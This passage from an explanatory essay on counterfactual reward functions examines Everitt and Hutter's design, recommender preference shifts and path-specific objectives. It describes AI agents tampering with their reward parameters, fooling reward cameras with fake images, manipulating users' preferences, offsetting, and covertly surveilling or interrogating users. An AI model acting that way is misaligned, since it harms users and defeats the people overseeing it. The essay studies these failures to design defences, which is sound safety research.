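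They defend this with an example that has four possible outcomes. The probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under the action taken, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under an alternative. The second outcome occurred. One mechanism that reproduces all these numbers implies that the alternative would have led to the third outcome, and another implies the fourth. The third would be strange, because the alternative makes it less likely and leaves the probability of the second unchanged. The Gumbel-max model rules it out because the model satisfies a condition called counterfactual stability, which allows a different outcome only if the change of action multiplies its probability by a larger factor than it does the probability of the outcome that occurred.

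In the gridworld, early and late visits give the same probabilities, so the user chooses the same function in both histories under the Gumbel-max model. The model gives 1, whereas the pseudo-code gives 0.82. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data cannot test their assumption, and that any mechanism with the right probabilities fits the data equally well.

An alternative is to keep every causal model that fits and report the range of answers. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, derive exact formulas for this range. Let p be the probability of what happened, given the action taken, and q the probability of the outcome in question under the other action. Without further assumptions, the counterfactual probability of that outcome lies between these limits:

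lowest = max(0, (q − (1 − p)) / p)

highest = min(1, q / p)

For a user who wants diamonds, p and q are both 0.9, and the range runs from 0.89 to 1. For a user who wants rocks and chose "diamonds" by mistake, both are 0.1, and the range runs from 0 to 1. Weighting the two ranges by their posterior probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, gives a range of 0.8 to 1 for the counterfactual function, which matches the extremes found above.

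Such ranges are more informative when the environment is more predictable. In one gridworld that Lally and colleagues tested, the average width was 0.10, but in a noisier version it was 0.65. These widths fell to 0.08 and 0.55 under counterfactual stability and a related assumption, that an outcome which could have happened but did not should never become more likely in the counterfactual world. The uncertainty also builds up over many steps.

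Lally and colleagues use the ranges to find policies with the best worst case. In all five of their test environments, these policies did better in the worst case than policies based on the Gumbel-max model. An agent with a counterfactual reward function could be cautious in the same way. In the table's second case, with a loss of 6, it would assume a probability of 0.8 and leave the diamond outside. However, the proof that the counterfactual construction is uninfluenceable averages over one fixed model, so it does not directly cover an agent that judges each plan by whichever model is worst for that plan.

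These formulas require exact probabilities. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends them to probabilities estimated from limited data, which are known only to lie within an interval. If the user's reliability in the gridworld could be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.95, the range for the counterfactual function would widen from 0.8–1 to 0.6–1.

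Neither paper solves the agent's whole problem. Both cover only Markov decision processes in which the agent can see the state and the background causes at one time step are independent of those at the next. But the user's wishes are a hidden cause that lasts for the whole episode and shapes both histories. The gridworld calculation worked only because it took as given the user's reliability and the prior over those wishes.

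### Stable mechanisms and the data to learn them

Everitt and Hutter claim that the agent can learn to estimate the counterfactual function if "learnable and stable causal mechanisms" produce the reward function and work the same way in both histories. The user's choices can differ between the histories, but the same rule must lead from circumstances to choice in both. A user who corrects the reward function only after seeing a rock in the goal area meets the condition, because one rule covers both the history with the rock and the history without it. A user who trusts the agent less after catching it at the parameter tiles also meets it, as long as the agent's model includes that reaction. The condition fails if the rule changes, for example because a new person takes over the controls in the real history for reasons the model leaves out.

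Learning the rule requires data on how users behave when the agent follows π_safe. Designers can collect these data by running π_safe, which should be safer than most other experiments. The data show what users in general would do. To connect this with one user's behaviour in the real history, designers also need episodes in which the same people interact with both the safe policy and the agent's usual behaviour, as in the test with two visits. If people are more consistent between visits than they would be if their mistakes were independent, that suggests lasting misunderstandings rather than slips. This evidence is indirect because it relies on the assumption that whatever persists between visits would also persist between the real history and the counterfactual one.

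Long episodes make this harder. If π_safe waits beside the user, predicting the sixth month requires knowing how people treat a machine that has stood next to them for half a year, and a data set of short visits contains little evidence about that.

Missing variables can also mislead the agent without any visible sign. Oberst and Sontag tested their method on 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, who had been treated by a nearly optimal policy. The researchers hid the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes, then used the remaining data to learn a model and a new treatment policy. The counterfactual predictions favoured the new policy, but it did worse than the old one in the simulator. The model had learned that stopping treatment usually leads to discharge when the three visible vital signs are normal, but it had no data on glucose, which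 was dangerously low in some patients. The researchers found the fault by checking individual cases against the hidden records. Similarly, if users' corrections depend on something the agent does not record, its estimate of Θ̃ could be wrong however many updates it has seen.

### Would a capable agent learn the model anyway?

Some theoretical results suggest that designers may not have to supply all of this knowledge. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it can adapt to a large enough set of changes in that environment. The model is exact if the agent always adapts perfectly. If the agent falls slightly short, the model may omit weak causal links, and its errors grow in proportion to the shortfall. The proof recovers the causal graph and its probabilities from how the agent's decisions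 change as the environment does.

If a user's reactions affect how well the agent performs, this is a reason to expect a capable agent to understand them. But the model in the theorem is a causal Bayesian network, which determines associations and the effects of interventions but not counterfactuals. An agent could have a perfect model of this kind and still not know whether the answer in the gridworld is 0.82 or 1. The theorem also covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not affect the environment, such as classifying images. This excludes Markov decision processes, as Richens and Everitt note, and it excludes tasks in which the agent can tamper with its reward function, because tampering affects the environment.

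*General agents contain world models* (2025) similarly concludes that agents able to pursue many goals over several steps must have learned the transition probabilities of their environment, although an agent that cares only about the immediate result need not have. This covers the tasks that the earlier theorem leaves out, but it guarantees less causal knowledge, because transition probabilities do not always reveal which parts of a state influence which others. The paper tentatively suggests a hierarchy like Pearl's, in which different abilities require different depths of causal knowledge. Oberst and Sontag had already shown that even full knowledge of a Markov decision process does not determine its counterfactuals. A more capable agent can therefore estimate the probabilities in the example better, but the rule for connecting the two histories has to come from an assumption.

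### What the inference costs

Even with the right model, applying Bayes' rule exactly takes a lot of computation, because the agent must evaluate every candidate for the intended reward function. The gridworld's two parameters allow four candidates, but thirty parameters with two values each allow more than a billion.

The 2018 version avoids the search over intended reward functions, but Everitt and Hutter point out that the agent must instead simulate the counterfactual training data and train the reward predictor on it, in principle again at every time step. An agent that compares 100 plans, with 100 simulated data sets for each, would need 10,000 training runs before taking one action. Everitt and Hutter expect that more efficient approximations may be possible but do not describe any.

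Computing the range of counterfactuals used to be even harder, because the general method considers every possible rule that assigns a next state to each combination of state and action. With 16 states and 4 actions, there are 16⁶⁴ (about 10⁷⁷) such rules. Lally and colleagues derived formulas that make this search unnecessary. On their noisier gridworld, the calculation took a third of a second on average, compared with 55 seconds for the Gumbel-max model, which relies on random sampling. On the sepsis simulation it still took more than eleven minutes, and an agent that plans by imagining many histories would have to repeat the calculation for each one.

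## Which policy can serve as the safe policy?

Predicting what the user would do under π_safe helps only if π_safe would lead the user to set a good reward function. The construction does not guarantee this. The method of Armstrong and colleagues makes a learning process uninfluenceable with any fixed policy, including a bad one. Suppose π_safe steps onto the diamond tile in the gridworld once and then avoids the user. Both counterfactual parameters end up at +1, so the real agent brings in all three objects, just as the standard agent did. The agent has no reason to touch the tiles itself, because the tampering has already happened in the counterfactual history.

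The safe policy therefore has to meet two demands. It should barely influence how the user sets the reward function, and the resulting function should reward what the user wants. Everitt and Hutter hope that meeting the first demand will help with the second, since a user who hasn't been manipulated is more likely to choose a function that reflects their wishes. But people seldom write down everything they want from a machine without being prompted. They find out what to ask for by watching it work, seeing it make mistakes and answering its questions, all of which affect what they ask for.

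Everitt and Hutter also want π_safe to be a policy that nobody has optimised, since a policy trained hard enough to earn reward might find the parameter tiles. The 2019 version of their paper is slightly more permissive and suggests that designers could train the safe policy in an isolated simulation until it is reasonably competent, perhaps still below human level, and then stop. Such a policy would do some useful work, so the user would have something to react to. The designers would have to judge how competent the policy can safely become.

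### An agent that does nothing

Armstrong and O'Rourke give two standard choices for the default policy, an inactive agent and an agent that only tries to learn. They consider their method good if people's choice of reward function under the default policy is known to have desirable properties.

"Inactive" can mean that nobody switches the agent on, or that it is on but never does anything. The difference matters when a person sets the reward function. If a household robot stays in its box, its owner has no reason to change its settings, so the counterfactual function keeps the factory settings. If the robot stands motionless in the kitchen, the owner may think it is broken and try different settings to get it moving. The counterfactual function then reflects the owner's attempt to fix the robot rather than what the owner wants it to do.

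Even a patient user may never give feedback, which leaves faulty settings in place, as would happen in the gridworld if π_safe stood still. Suppose every user wants diamonds, but only 10% of them would correct the faulty settings without a visit from the robot. If the agent knows nothing more about its user, a diamond is worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 per step and a rock is worth 0.8, so the agent brings in both rocks even though no user wants them.

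Doing nothing can also have large effects. If a car stops steering on a bend, it will crash, and its owner will then give instructions about the crash. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* measures an AI's influence against an inactive policy. It acknowledges that such a policy can be hard to define in practice, and recommends extra caution about the AI's influence on people in those cases.

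An inactive policy works best when people set the reward function on their own schedule and for their own reasons. For example, if a company rewrites its robots' instructions every month, whether or not the robots did anything, an inactive policy would yield a useful counterfactual reward function.

### An agent that asks

A pure learning policy follows a script for finding out which reward function is right. A very persistent one may be unsafe even though the agent only simulates it, because designers would still have to run it on real people to collect the data the agent learns from.

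A bigger problem is that the user's answers may be unreliable. If a policy keeps questioning the user until it gets a definite answer, a tired user may say whatever ends the conversation. The real agent would then act on that answer, even though the questioning never happened and the user would have given the answer only under pressure.

A short scripted visit puts less pressure on the user. It works in the gridworld because the user tile always restores the intended settings and the agent's presence never affects them. A real person could be away, mistaken or annoyed by the robot's visits. The script also determines whose wishes count, as in the career experiment, where the default policy goes to the mother. Designers of a real system would have to decide whom the agent asks, how often, and which options it offers. Armstrong and colleagues accept that uninfluenceable learning requires people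 to work out a great deal rigorously in advance. They write that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable.

Designers can test part of this by running several versions of the script, for example with the robot arriving at different times of day or listing rocks before diamonds. If such details change the settings people choose, the policy has too much influence. But consistent answers don't show that the settings are right, because people can make the same mistake every time.

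### A random recommender as the safe policy

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried a similar comparison on simulated users. Like the system that chose posts to earn clicks, a recommender that plans far enough ahead can gain by shifting users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. The users' preferences play the role of the implemented reward function.

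A recommender has to show something, so it cannot do nothing. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would have compared each user's preferences with those of someone who could see all the content, take it in and choose freely. No such person exists, so they used a recommender that shows items at random, and called the resulting changes "natural preference shifts".

In Carroll and colleagues' model, a user's preferences at time t are a vector uₜ and an item is a vector xₜ. The user's engagement is the product uₜᵀxₜ, which is high when the two vectors point the same way. They compute the counterfactual score by keeping the item that the user picked under the real recommender but replacing uₜ with the preferences this user would have had under the random one. Another score uses the user's initial preferences. They trained some recommenders to maximise engagement alone and others to maximise the equally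 weighted sum of engagement and these two scores.

The simulated users all started with similar preferences. Carroll and colleagues made users more predictable, and so more profitable, in two other regions of the preference space, which gave a far-sighted recommender a reason to move them there. In the table, the short-sighted systems consider only the user's next choice, while the far-sighted ones plan over many choices. Each figure is the average total per user across 1,000 simulated users.

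| Preferences used to score the chosen items | Short-sighted, engagement only | Far-sighted, engagement only | Short-sighted, all three scores | Far-sighted, all three scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's actual preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under the random recommender | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

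The far-sighted system that maximised only engagement had the highest engagement, but its users ended up choosing items that they would on balance have disliked if they had seen random recommendations instead. Training on all three scores reversed this effect on users' choices but lowered engagement by about 30%.

A real company can't observe its users' preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a neural network to infer them from records of what users saw and chose. They then used the network to simulate users for training new recommenders. Under the users' true preferences, the far-sighted system trained this way on all three scores reached a sum of 15.52, while the one trained on engagement alone reached 3.36. The network ranked the two correctly but estimated the engagement-only system's sum at 7.17, more than double its true value. An error in this direction is worrying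 because it makes the more manipulative system look better than it is.

These results are weaker evidence for the counterfactual method than they may seem. The winning system was trained to maximise the same sum that ranks the systems, so a high sum doesn't show that users are better off. The objective still includes engagement under the users' actual preferences, which leaves some incentive to change them. Carroll and colleagues did not test the counterfactual score alone. They also assumed they knew roughly how preferences turn into choices, and warn that real people's preferences change in more complicated ways.

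The simulated users' preferences also drifted under the random recommender, towards the opposite region from the one the trained systems favoured. Farquhar and colleagues likewise found that random recommendations changed preferences in a simulation where users become more interested in the topics they see. They compared three forecasts of how preferences would develop by default: under random recommendations, under a simple rule that slightly strengthens each user's favourite topic, and with no change at all. Using any of the three slowed the drift by a similar amount without meaningfully reducing accuracy, though the forecast based on random recommendations did marginally better. The choice may matter more where people's preferences change less regularly.

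### When the two histories drift apart

The real and counterfactual histories start in the same state, but most of the agent's useful work makes them diverge. Suppose π_safe keeps a gardening robot in its shed except for a daily visit to its owner for instructions. In the first spring, the owner wants vegetable beds in place of the lawn, and the real robot digs them. In the counterfactual history, the robot asks every day and never digs. By the second spring, the owner in that history has given up on vegetables and sets the reward function to favour short grass. The real robot is scored with that function, so it digs up the vegetables and sows a lawn.

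The counterfactual owner still has a lawn and sensibly wants short grass, but R(Sₜ; Θ̃ₜ) applies that wish to a garden that the real robot has already transformed. The counterfactual owner also never sees the real robot's mistakes, and so can't correct them.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes similar behaviour in an agent that is penalised according to how far the actual state is from the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing since the start. In one gridworld, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent takes the vase off the belt, collects its reward and then puts the vase back so that it breaks. The paper calls this "offsetting".

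How fast the histories separate depends on what the agent does. Events with other causes, such as a drought or an illness in the family, happen in both, so the counterfactual user can adapt to them. The counterfactual history lacks only the changes that result from the agent's behaviour. These may stay small for years if the agent is a robot that tidies one room, but if it is a system that millions of people use every day, it would be difficult even to describe the world without it.

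### Restarting the comparison

Krakovna and colleagues avoid offsetting by restarting the comparison at every step. They compare the real state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its last action. The agent gets only one penalty for saving the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting the vase back.

Designers could restart a counterfactual reward function in the same way. After a restart at time k, Θ̃ₜ would be the parameter in place at time t if the agent had followed π_safe from time k onwards. Both owners would then have vegetable beds in the second spring. But both histories would also start from the reward function in place at time k, including any changes the agent had made to it.

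Suppose the designers restart the comparison in the gridworld every ten steps. If π_safe does nothing, an agent that sets both parameters to +1 just before a restart can earn 3 per step for the next ten steps instead of 1, a gain of 20. If π_safe goes to the user, the false settings last only until the simulated agent reaches the user. From three steps away, the gain is at most 6, before counting the work of removing the rocks again. But the agent can choose where to stand at the restart, and the further it is from the user, the longer the false settings last.

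An agent has this incentive only if it takes the coming restart into account. Farquhar and colleagues restart at every decision, but their agent plans as though the current comparison will last to the end, so it has no incentive to change the starting point of the next one. However, it will exploit changes it causes by accident. In their ice-cream experiment, they gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. If a random action pushed the person into the river, the agent deliberately took the short route afterwards. Its average reward was 1.43, compared with 1 for an agent that never acted at random, but fell to 0.9 once they counted a penalty of 11 for each push.

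Farquhar and colleagues often want this flexibility, since an agent should adapt to the world as it finds it. But if an agent accidentally flipped a parameter tile of its reward function, it would treat the new setting as the user's choice after the next restart, unless π_safe led the user to correct it.

Restarts can also hide slow effects. If Krakovna and colleagues' agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next comparison. By the time it breaks, it is on the belt in both histories, so the agent gets no penalty for the break. Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by projecting both histories into the future at each step. Similarly, a robot's remark could lead its owner to change the reward function a month later. With weekly restarts, the remark would be part of both histories by then, and the change would look like the owner's own idea.

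An earlier method by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike moves recommenders between separate groups of users, so that a system doesn't immediately benefit from the changes it causes. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this weakens the incentive to cause such changes but doesn't remove it, because each system returns to the same group after a fixed number of steps. The groups also become less alike between visits, so the method works poorly over many time steps.

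### Preferences that change for good reasons

A student who comes to love poetry because of an AI tutor has a real preference that the tutor caused. If π_safe teaches nothing, the counterfactual student doesn't care about poetry, so the tutor gets no reward for serving the new interest. Restarting the comparison once the student has developed the new interest would count it, but would also count a preference created by flattery.

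*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines people whose moral choices change over time. It distinguishes "legitimate" changes, which an AI should take into account, from "illegitimate" ones, which the AI might ignore. Some participants may have been working out their preferences as they made decisions, in which case their later choices are the better guide. A safe policy that never gives people a decision to make would miss what they learn by deciding.

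*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* analyses an objective called "natural shifts reward", which closely resembles a counterfactual reward function with an inactive safe policy:

E[ Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

Here θ is a person's state of mind, R_θ is the reward function that goes with it, and π_noop is the inactive policy. The objective scores each real step with the reward functions the person might have had at that time without the system, weighted by their probabilities. Unlike Everitt and Hutter's agent, it doesn't revise these probabilities after observing how the real person behaves.

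This objective avoids some cases of lock-in. In one of the paper's examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. He hates them at first, but they turn him into a believer who wants more. If the system leaves him alone, he returns to his original views after one step. Suppose Bob is already a believer when the system starts. If the system is scored with his initial preferences, it shows him conspiracy theories forever. With natural shifts, it has a reason to show them only at the first step, because after that it is scored with the preferences he would have had without it.

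The objective fails in another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. In the counterfactual history, where the system leaves him alone, he never pursues this ambition and so never loses it. The system is therefore rewarded for urging him to become a poet. Satisfying his old preferences changes them as a side effect, because once he is a poet he hates it and would rate each further step at −10. The system keeps encouraging him anyway, since the objective doesn't count his new opinion.

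The paper also argues that the mathematics alone cannot always show which changes are legitimate. The structure and numbers of Bob's case also fit a story in which the influence seems desirable, such as one where Bob dislikes exercise until someone persuades him to take it up, and is glad afterwards. The choice of safe policy doesn't distinguish the two stories, because under inaction Bob would lack the new preference in both.

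Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study the opposite risk, that an assistant holds people to values that no longer suit their circumstances. In their model, V stands for a person's values, M for the assistant's record of them and E for the values that would best fit current conditions. Leaving aside random changes and the influence of other people, at each step:

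- the person's values move a fraction w of the way towards E and a fraction α of the way towards M;
- the assistant's record moves a fraction λ of the way towards V.

If conditions change by a steady amount v per step, these rules lead to a constant gap:

E − V = (v / w)(1 + α / λ)

With w = 0.1 and no influence from the assistant, the person's values are 10 steps behind. If α and λ are also 0.1, they are 20 steps behind, and if the assistant updates its record ten times more slowly, they are 110 steps behind. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt to changing values. Their model uses assumed rules rather than data about people, but it shows how harmful an outdated record can be. A counterfactual reward function keeps up with changes that would have happened anyway, because the counterfactual user lives through them too. For changes the agent itself causes, it resembles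 a record that never updates.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that designers treat how preferences form and change as part of the alignment problem. It argues that a system which only satisfies expressed preferences may be respecting people's choices or shaping what they come to want, and that we can't tell which from how well it satisfies those preferences.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* offers a test that doesn't require anyone to decide which changes are legitimate. A policy passes if it scores at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. From the policies that pass, the system picks one for which no alternative scores higher under one of these functions without scoring lower under another. This would allow a tutor to awaken an interest in poetry if the student would approve both before and after. But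 in Bob's case only inaction passes, because the Bob who rejects conspiracy theories and the Bob who believes them disagree about everything else the system could do.

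## What harm can the agent still do without a reason to tamper?

Under the assumptions behind Claim 5, the only goal that an agent with a counterfactual reward function has for the implemented function is to make it more informative. This could still cause harm, because the agent may go to great lengths to learn what the user wants.

### What the agent would pay to find out

Suppose the agent thinks the counterfactual function is "diamonds" with probability 0.8 (+1 for each diamond, −1 for each rock) and "rocks" with probability 0.2 (the reverse). The grid holds one diamond and two rocks. If the agent acts at once, it does best to bring in only the diamond, for an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per step. If it first finds out which function is right, it can bring in the diamond if the answer is "diamonds" and both rocks if it is "rocks", for an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 per step. It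 would therefore give up to 0.6 per step to find out.

Decision analysts call this difference the value of information. Everitt and colleagues say a variable has value of information if the agent could get more reward by observing it before acting. Uncertainty alone doesn't give a variable this value. If the two candidate functions disagreed only about rocks the agent couldn't reach, knowing which was right wouldn't change what the agent did, so the knowledge would have no value.

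If the agent gives "diamonds" a probability p of at least one half, the information is worth (2 − p) − (2p − 1) = 3(1 − p) per step. An agent that is 99% sure would gain only 0.03 per step by becoming certain, but over 10,000 steps this adds up to 300, about as much as the diamond earns in 300 steps. An agent that expects to run for a long time can have a reason to keep investigating even when it is almost certain.

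The reward function in the gridworld counts only rocks and diamonds, not the user's discomfort, so the agent loses no reward by waking the user at night with questions. A user who had seen this behaviour might add a penalty for it. But Θ̃ comes from a user who has seen only π_safe and may never think to add one.

Everitt and Hutter expect the agent's goal of learning more about its task to be welcome in many cases, but it could also lead the agent to forcefully interrogate the user. Because they cannot rule this out, they consider the guarantee somewhat weaker than that for a version of current-reward-function optimisation. In that design, the agent judges predicted futures by its present reward function, so it gains nothing from information about later ones.

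Covert surveillance may be a more likely harm than intimidation. The agent has an incentive to find out what the user would have chosen under π_safe, and a frightened user may not answer truthfully. Secretly reading the user's messages could give the agent more accurate information.

Everitt and Hutter suggest that an agent may also cause fewer unwanted side effects if it is uncertain about its reward function and plans for several possible ones. In the gridworld, the agent can push objects but not pull them, so it cannot get a rock back out of a corner. If it might still need the rock, it has a reason not to push it there. But this caution covers only things that at least one of the possible reward functions rewards or penalises.

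### Influence as a side effect

A recommender that maximises clicks can get more of them by changing its users' opinions. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) proposes replacing the real clicks in its objective with clicks predicted from a model of each user's original opinions. Changing those opinions then no longer affects the reward. A counterfactual reward function works in much the same way, since it also replaces something the agent can change with something it can't.

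An example from Koen Holtman shows what this achieves. A recommender picks five posts, and the user sees a link to each one only after clicking the link before it. The user clicks a link to a cat post half the time and a link to a first panda post 40% of the time. After reading one panda post, however, the user likes pandas so much that they click every later panda link. The expected numbers of clicks are:

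| Posts | Expected clicks | Expected clicks with the original opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Five about cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five about pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

A recommender that maximises real clicks chooses pandas because the first post changes the user's opinions. It chooses cats if its objective uses the user's original opinions instead.

The posts still affect the user's opinions. If every available post changes people's minds, the recommender will change them whichever posts it picks. The most persuasive posts may also be the ones a user would have clicked anyway. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user whose current views make them most interested in content that happens to radicalise them.

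Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, uses the term "impact incentive" for influence of this kind. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy can move that variable more than a set distance from the value it would have had under a baseline policy. Unlike an instrumental goal, an impact incentive requires only that the decision can affect both the variable and the reward, even along separate paths.

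The gridworld diagram has both paths, A₁ → Θ₂ and A₁ → S₂ → R₂, so an agent with no reason to tamper can still flip a parameter every time. This happens if the tile that flips the parameter lies on the shortest route to the diamond.

Designers could penalize such effects, but Carey points out that a penalty for moving a variable away from its baseline makes the reward depend on that variable again, so the agent gains an instrumental goal to hold it in place. Designers may want this if a recommender should protect its users from extremist material that other people post, but it is a bad choice if users should be free to develop new interests, which the recommender would then have a reason to prevent.

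Whether an effect counts as a goal or a side effect can also depend on how the analyst draws the diagram. Carey illustrates this with an example he credits to Paul Christiano, in which a system trained by Q-learning picks the action with the highest estimated reward. If the analyst treats the whole system as the agent, its action affects the next state and that state affects the reward, so influencing the state can be an instrumental goal. If the analyst treats only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, the next state comes after the estimate and is a side effect. The physical system is the same in both cases, and its influence on the next state may be just as finely tuned to produce reward.

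### When another variable acts as a proxy

Carey and colleagues warn that the lack of an incentive to control one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. This can happen in the click model if it learns from users who read many posts in a row, because its predictions will then include clicks that earlier posts caused by changing people's opinions. Carey and colleagues suggest training the model on users who each saw a single post, or using a model that assumes posts don't affect one another. Holtman objects that this assumption is false in practice, and that showing each user only one post would leave far less data to learn from.

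Carey later revised the objective to count the clicks a user would make after seeing "inert" posts that leave opinions unchanged. Designers would have to infer these clicks, because real users respond with the opinions they actually have. Carey notes that this is possible under the assumptions Carroll and colleagues made in their study of preference shifts.

Armstrong and Gorman's mobile game, in which an AI chooses opponents for new players, shows that a proxy can make the repair fail entirely. In a simpler version without the mace, the repair works. The opponent has either a longsword or an equally good sword that is flashier and more expensive. Players learn from either opponent that swords are useful, so only a changed opinion can explain why some of them buy the flashy one. When the AI has to use the players' original opinion, it predicts that everyone will buy the longsword and has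 no reason to show them the flashy sword.

With the mace in place of the flashy sword, what players have learned changes along with their opinion:

| Case | Weapon the player has learned about | Player's opinion | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent has the longsword | Longsword | Both are equally good | Longsword |
| Opponent has the mace | Mace | The mace is better | Mace |
| Opponent has the mace, but the player keeps the original opinion | Mace | Both are equally good | Never observed |

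The AI has to predict the last row from the first two, which fit two rules equally well. Either players buy the mace only if they overrate it, or they buy whichever weapon they have learned about. If the AI learns the second rule, the repair has no effect.

A few unusual players may eventually supply the missing row, but that could make matters worse. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The AI might then apply what it learned from this player to all the others. Designers could get better evidence by teaching some players to use the mace in a tutorial, without a defeat, but they would only think of this if they knew that the AI was using knowledge as a proxy for opinion.

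Everitt's team replied that an agent can have influence without an incentive. That is a fair defence of the definition, but it doesn't help the players. Holtman proposed protecting the players' knowledge as well as their opinions, so that the AI would predict purchases from what players originally knew and believed.

This would stop the AI from exploiting the mace, but it could find other ways to increase spending. In Holtman's example, it picks an opponent who is sure to win and steal the player's possessions, so the player has to buy replacements. Designers could keep adding protected variables, but each addition would make the AI worse at increasing sales. Holtman remarks that choosing opponents at random would be a simpler way to get the same result.

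### Path-specific objectives

The method that Farquhar and colleagues tested on the ice-cream agent covers repairs of this kind too. They call it a path-specific objective, because it credits an action only with its effects along chosen causal paths. Let Z be the protected variables, a the action the agent is considering and ā a default action. The value of a is then, up to a constant:

value(a) = E[ U(a, Z_ā) ]

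Here U is the total reward and Z_ā is the set of values that the protected variables would have had after the default action. An effect of a on anything outside Z counts in full. Different choices of Z and of the values to put in its place give several of the designs already described:

| Design | Protected variable | Value used in the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual reward function | Reward function | What it would have been under π_safe |
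| Current-reward-function optimisation | Reward function | What it is now |
| Recommender with original opinions | User's opinions | What they were at the start |

The method suits variables with three properties. Two of them make a variable "delicate": it is hard to write a reward for it, and an agent could easily do harm by influencing it deliberately. Farquhar and colleagues give several reasons why the reward might be hard to write. For example, a designer may have no ethical way to rank people's political views, or a law may forbid rewarding an agent for moving a market price. It is also hard to write a reward that protects the reward function itself, because a penalty for tampering has no effect once the agent has replaced the function that contains it.

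The third property is stability, which means that the agent is unlikely to do harm by influencing a variable it has no motive to influence. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right spots but survives fumbling and even being used as a mallet. The safety argument depends on stability because the method removes the agent's motive but leaves its influence.

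They consider stability a reasonable assumption for a reward function that designers can isolate from the rest of the system, but a more doubtful one for people's preferences. In their recommender simulation, an accurate system shows each user the same topics more often, which makes the user's preferences drift faster. A single example like this can show that a variable is unstable, but stability is hard to prove. A counterfactual reward function might therefore be safe from accidental changes while the agent's ordinary work still changes the user for the worse.

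Path-specific objectives are also hard to calculate. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't determine the effects these objectives depend on, so designers must use a simulation or make further assumptions. They also have to draw a causal graph with the right variables, which is where the mace example goes wrong. And they have to observe at least part of the protected variables, which can be difficult for something like a person's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues add that deciding what to protect is a complicated ethical choice.

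### Fooling the sensors

The calculations so far have assumed that the reward function receives the true state of the world. In practice, it receives an observation Oₜ, such as a camera image, so the agent's reward is R(Oₜ; Θ̃ₜ). The agent cannot influence the parameter Θ̃ₜ, but it may be able to interfere with the camera. This creates the path A₁ → camera → O₂ → R₂, which makes input tampering a possible instrumental goal.

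Everitt and Hutter give the example of a gridworld where the agent and the reward function share a camera that shows only four tiles. Each time the agent visits a certain tile, it adds a fake diamond to the camera's image. After four visits, every visible tile seems to hold a diamond. The agent then walks to the goal area and collects reward for all the diamonds that appear to be there. A counterfactual reward function that correctly gives +1 for each diamond doesn't prevent this, because it counts the fake diamonds too.

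The pictures also block the agent's own view, so it has some reason to keep the lens clear while it still needs to see. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent can cover that one without blocking its own view.

Protecting the camera is harder than protecting the reward function, because a planner can run a stored reward function on an imagined state but can't point an undamaged camera at an imagined room. It can even be unclear what has gone wrong. If the agent holds a photograph of a diamond in front of the lens, the camera still works perfectly and shows the photograph.

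One remedy is a history-based reward function, which receives every action and observation so far instead of only the latest image. Everitt and Hutter show that such a function can always prevent input tampering if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task. The function stops giving reward as soon as the agent departs from that policy. In the gridworld, it would give reward only if the agent stepped up, moved right and then stopped.

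This proves that a suitable function exists, but a designer who already knew the right policy could program the agent to follow it. A useful function would have to determine from the record whether the agent had finished the task, however it did so. For example, it could ignore any diamonds that appeared in the image when the agent visited the picture tile. This requires a designer or learning process that can tell accurate records from doctored ones.

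The other remedy, which Bill Hibbard proposed, is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs. An agent that plans with a predictive model keeps a belief state, Bₜ, which summarises what it has seen and done. If the agent taped a picture to its own lens, Bₜ can record that the diamond in the image is fake. A reward function that reads Bₜ correctly then gives no reward for the picture.

For this to work, the belief state has to track the real diamond. A model trained to predict observations will track it only if the diamond can affect what the agent sees later. In the gridworld it can, because trying to add a fifth picture removes all the others and clears the view. If the damage were permanent, the model could predict every future image without representing the real diamond.

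The reward function also has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent can earn reward by reaching belief states that the function misinterprets. This can happen when the agent changes its model. In an example from Everitt and Hutter, one model represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switched models, the same reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour.

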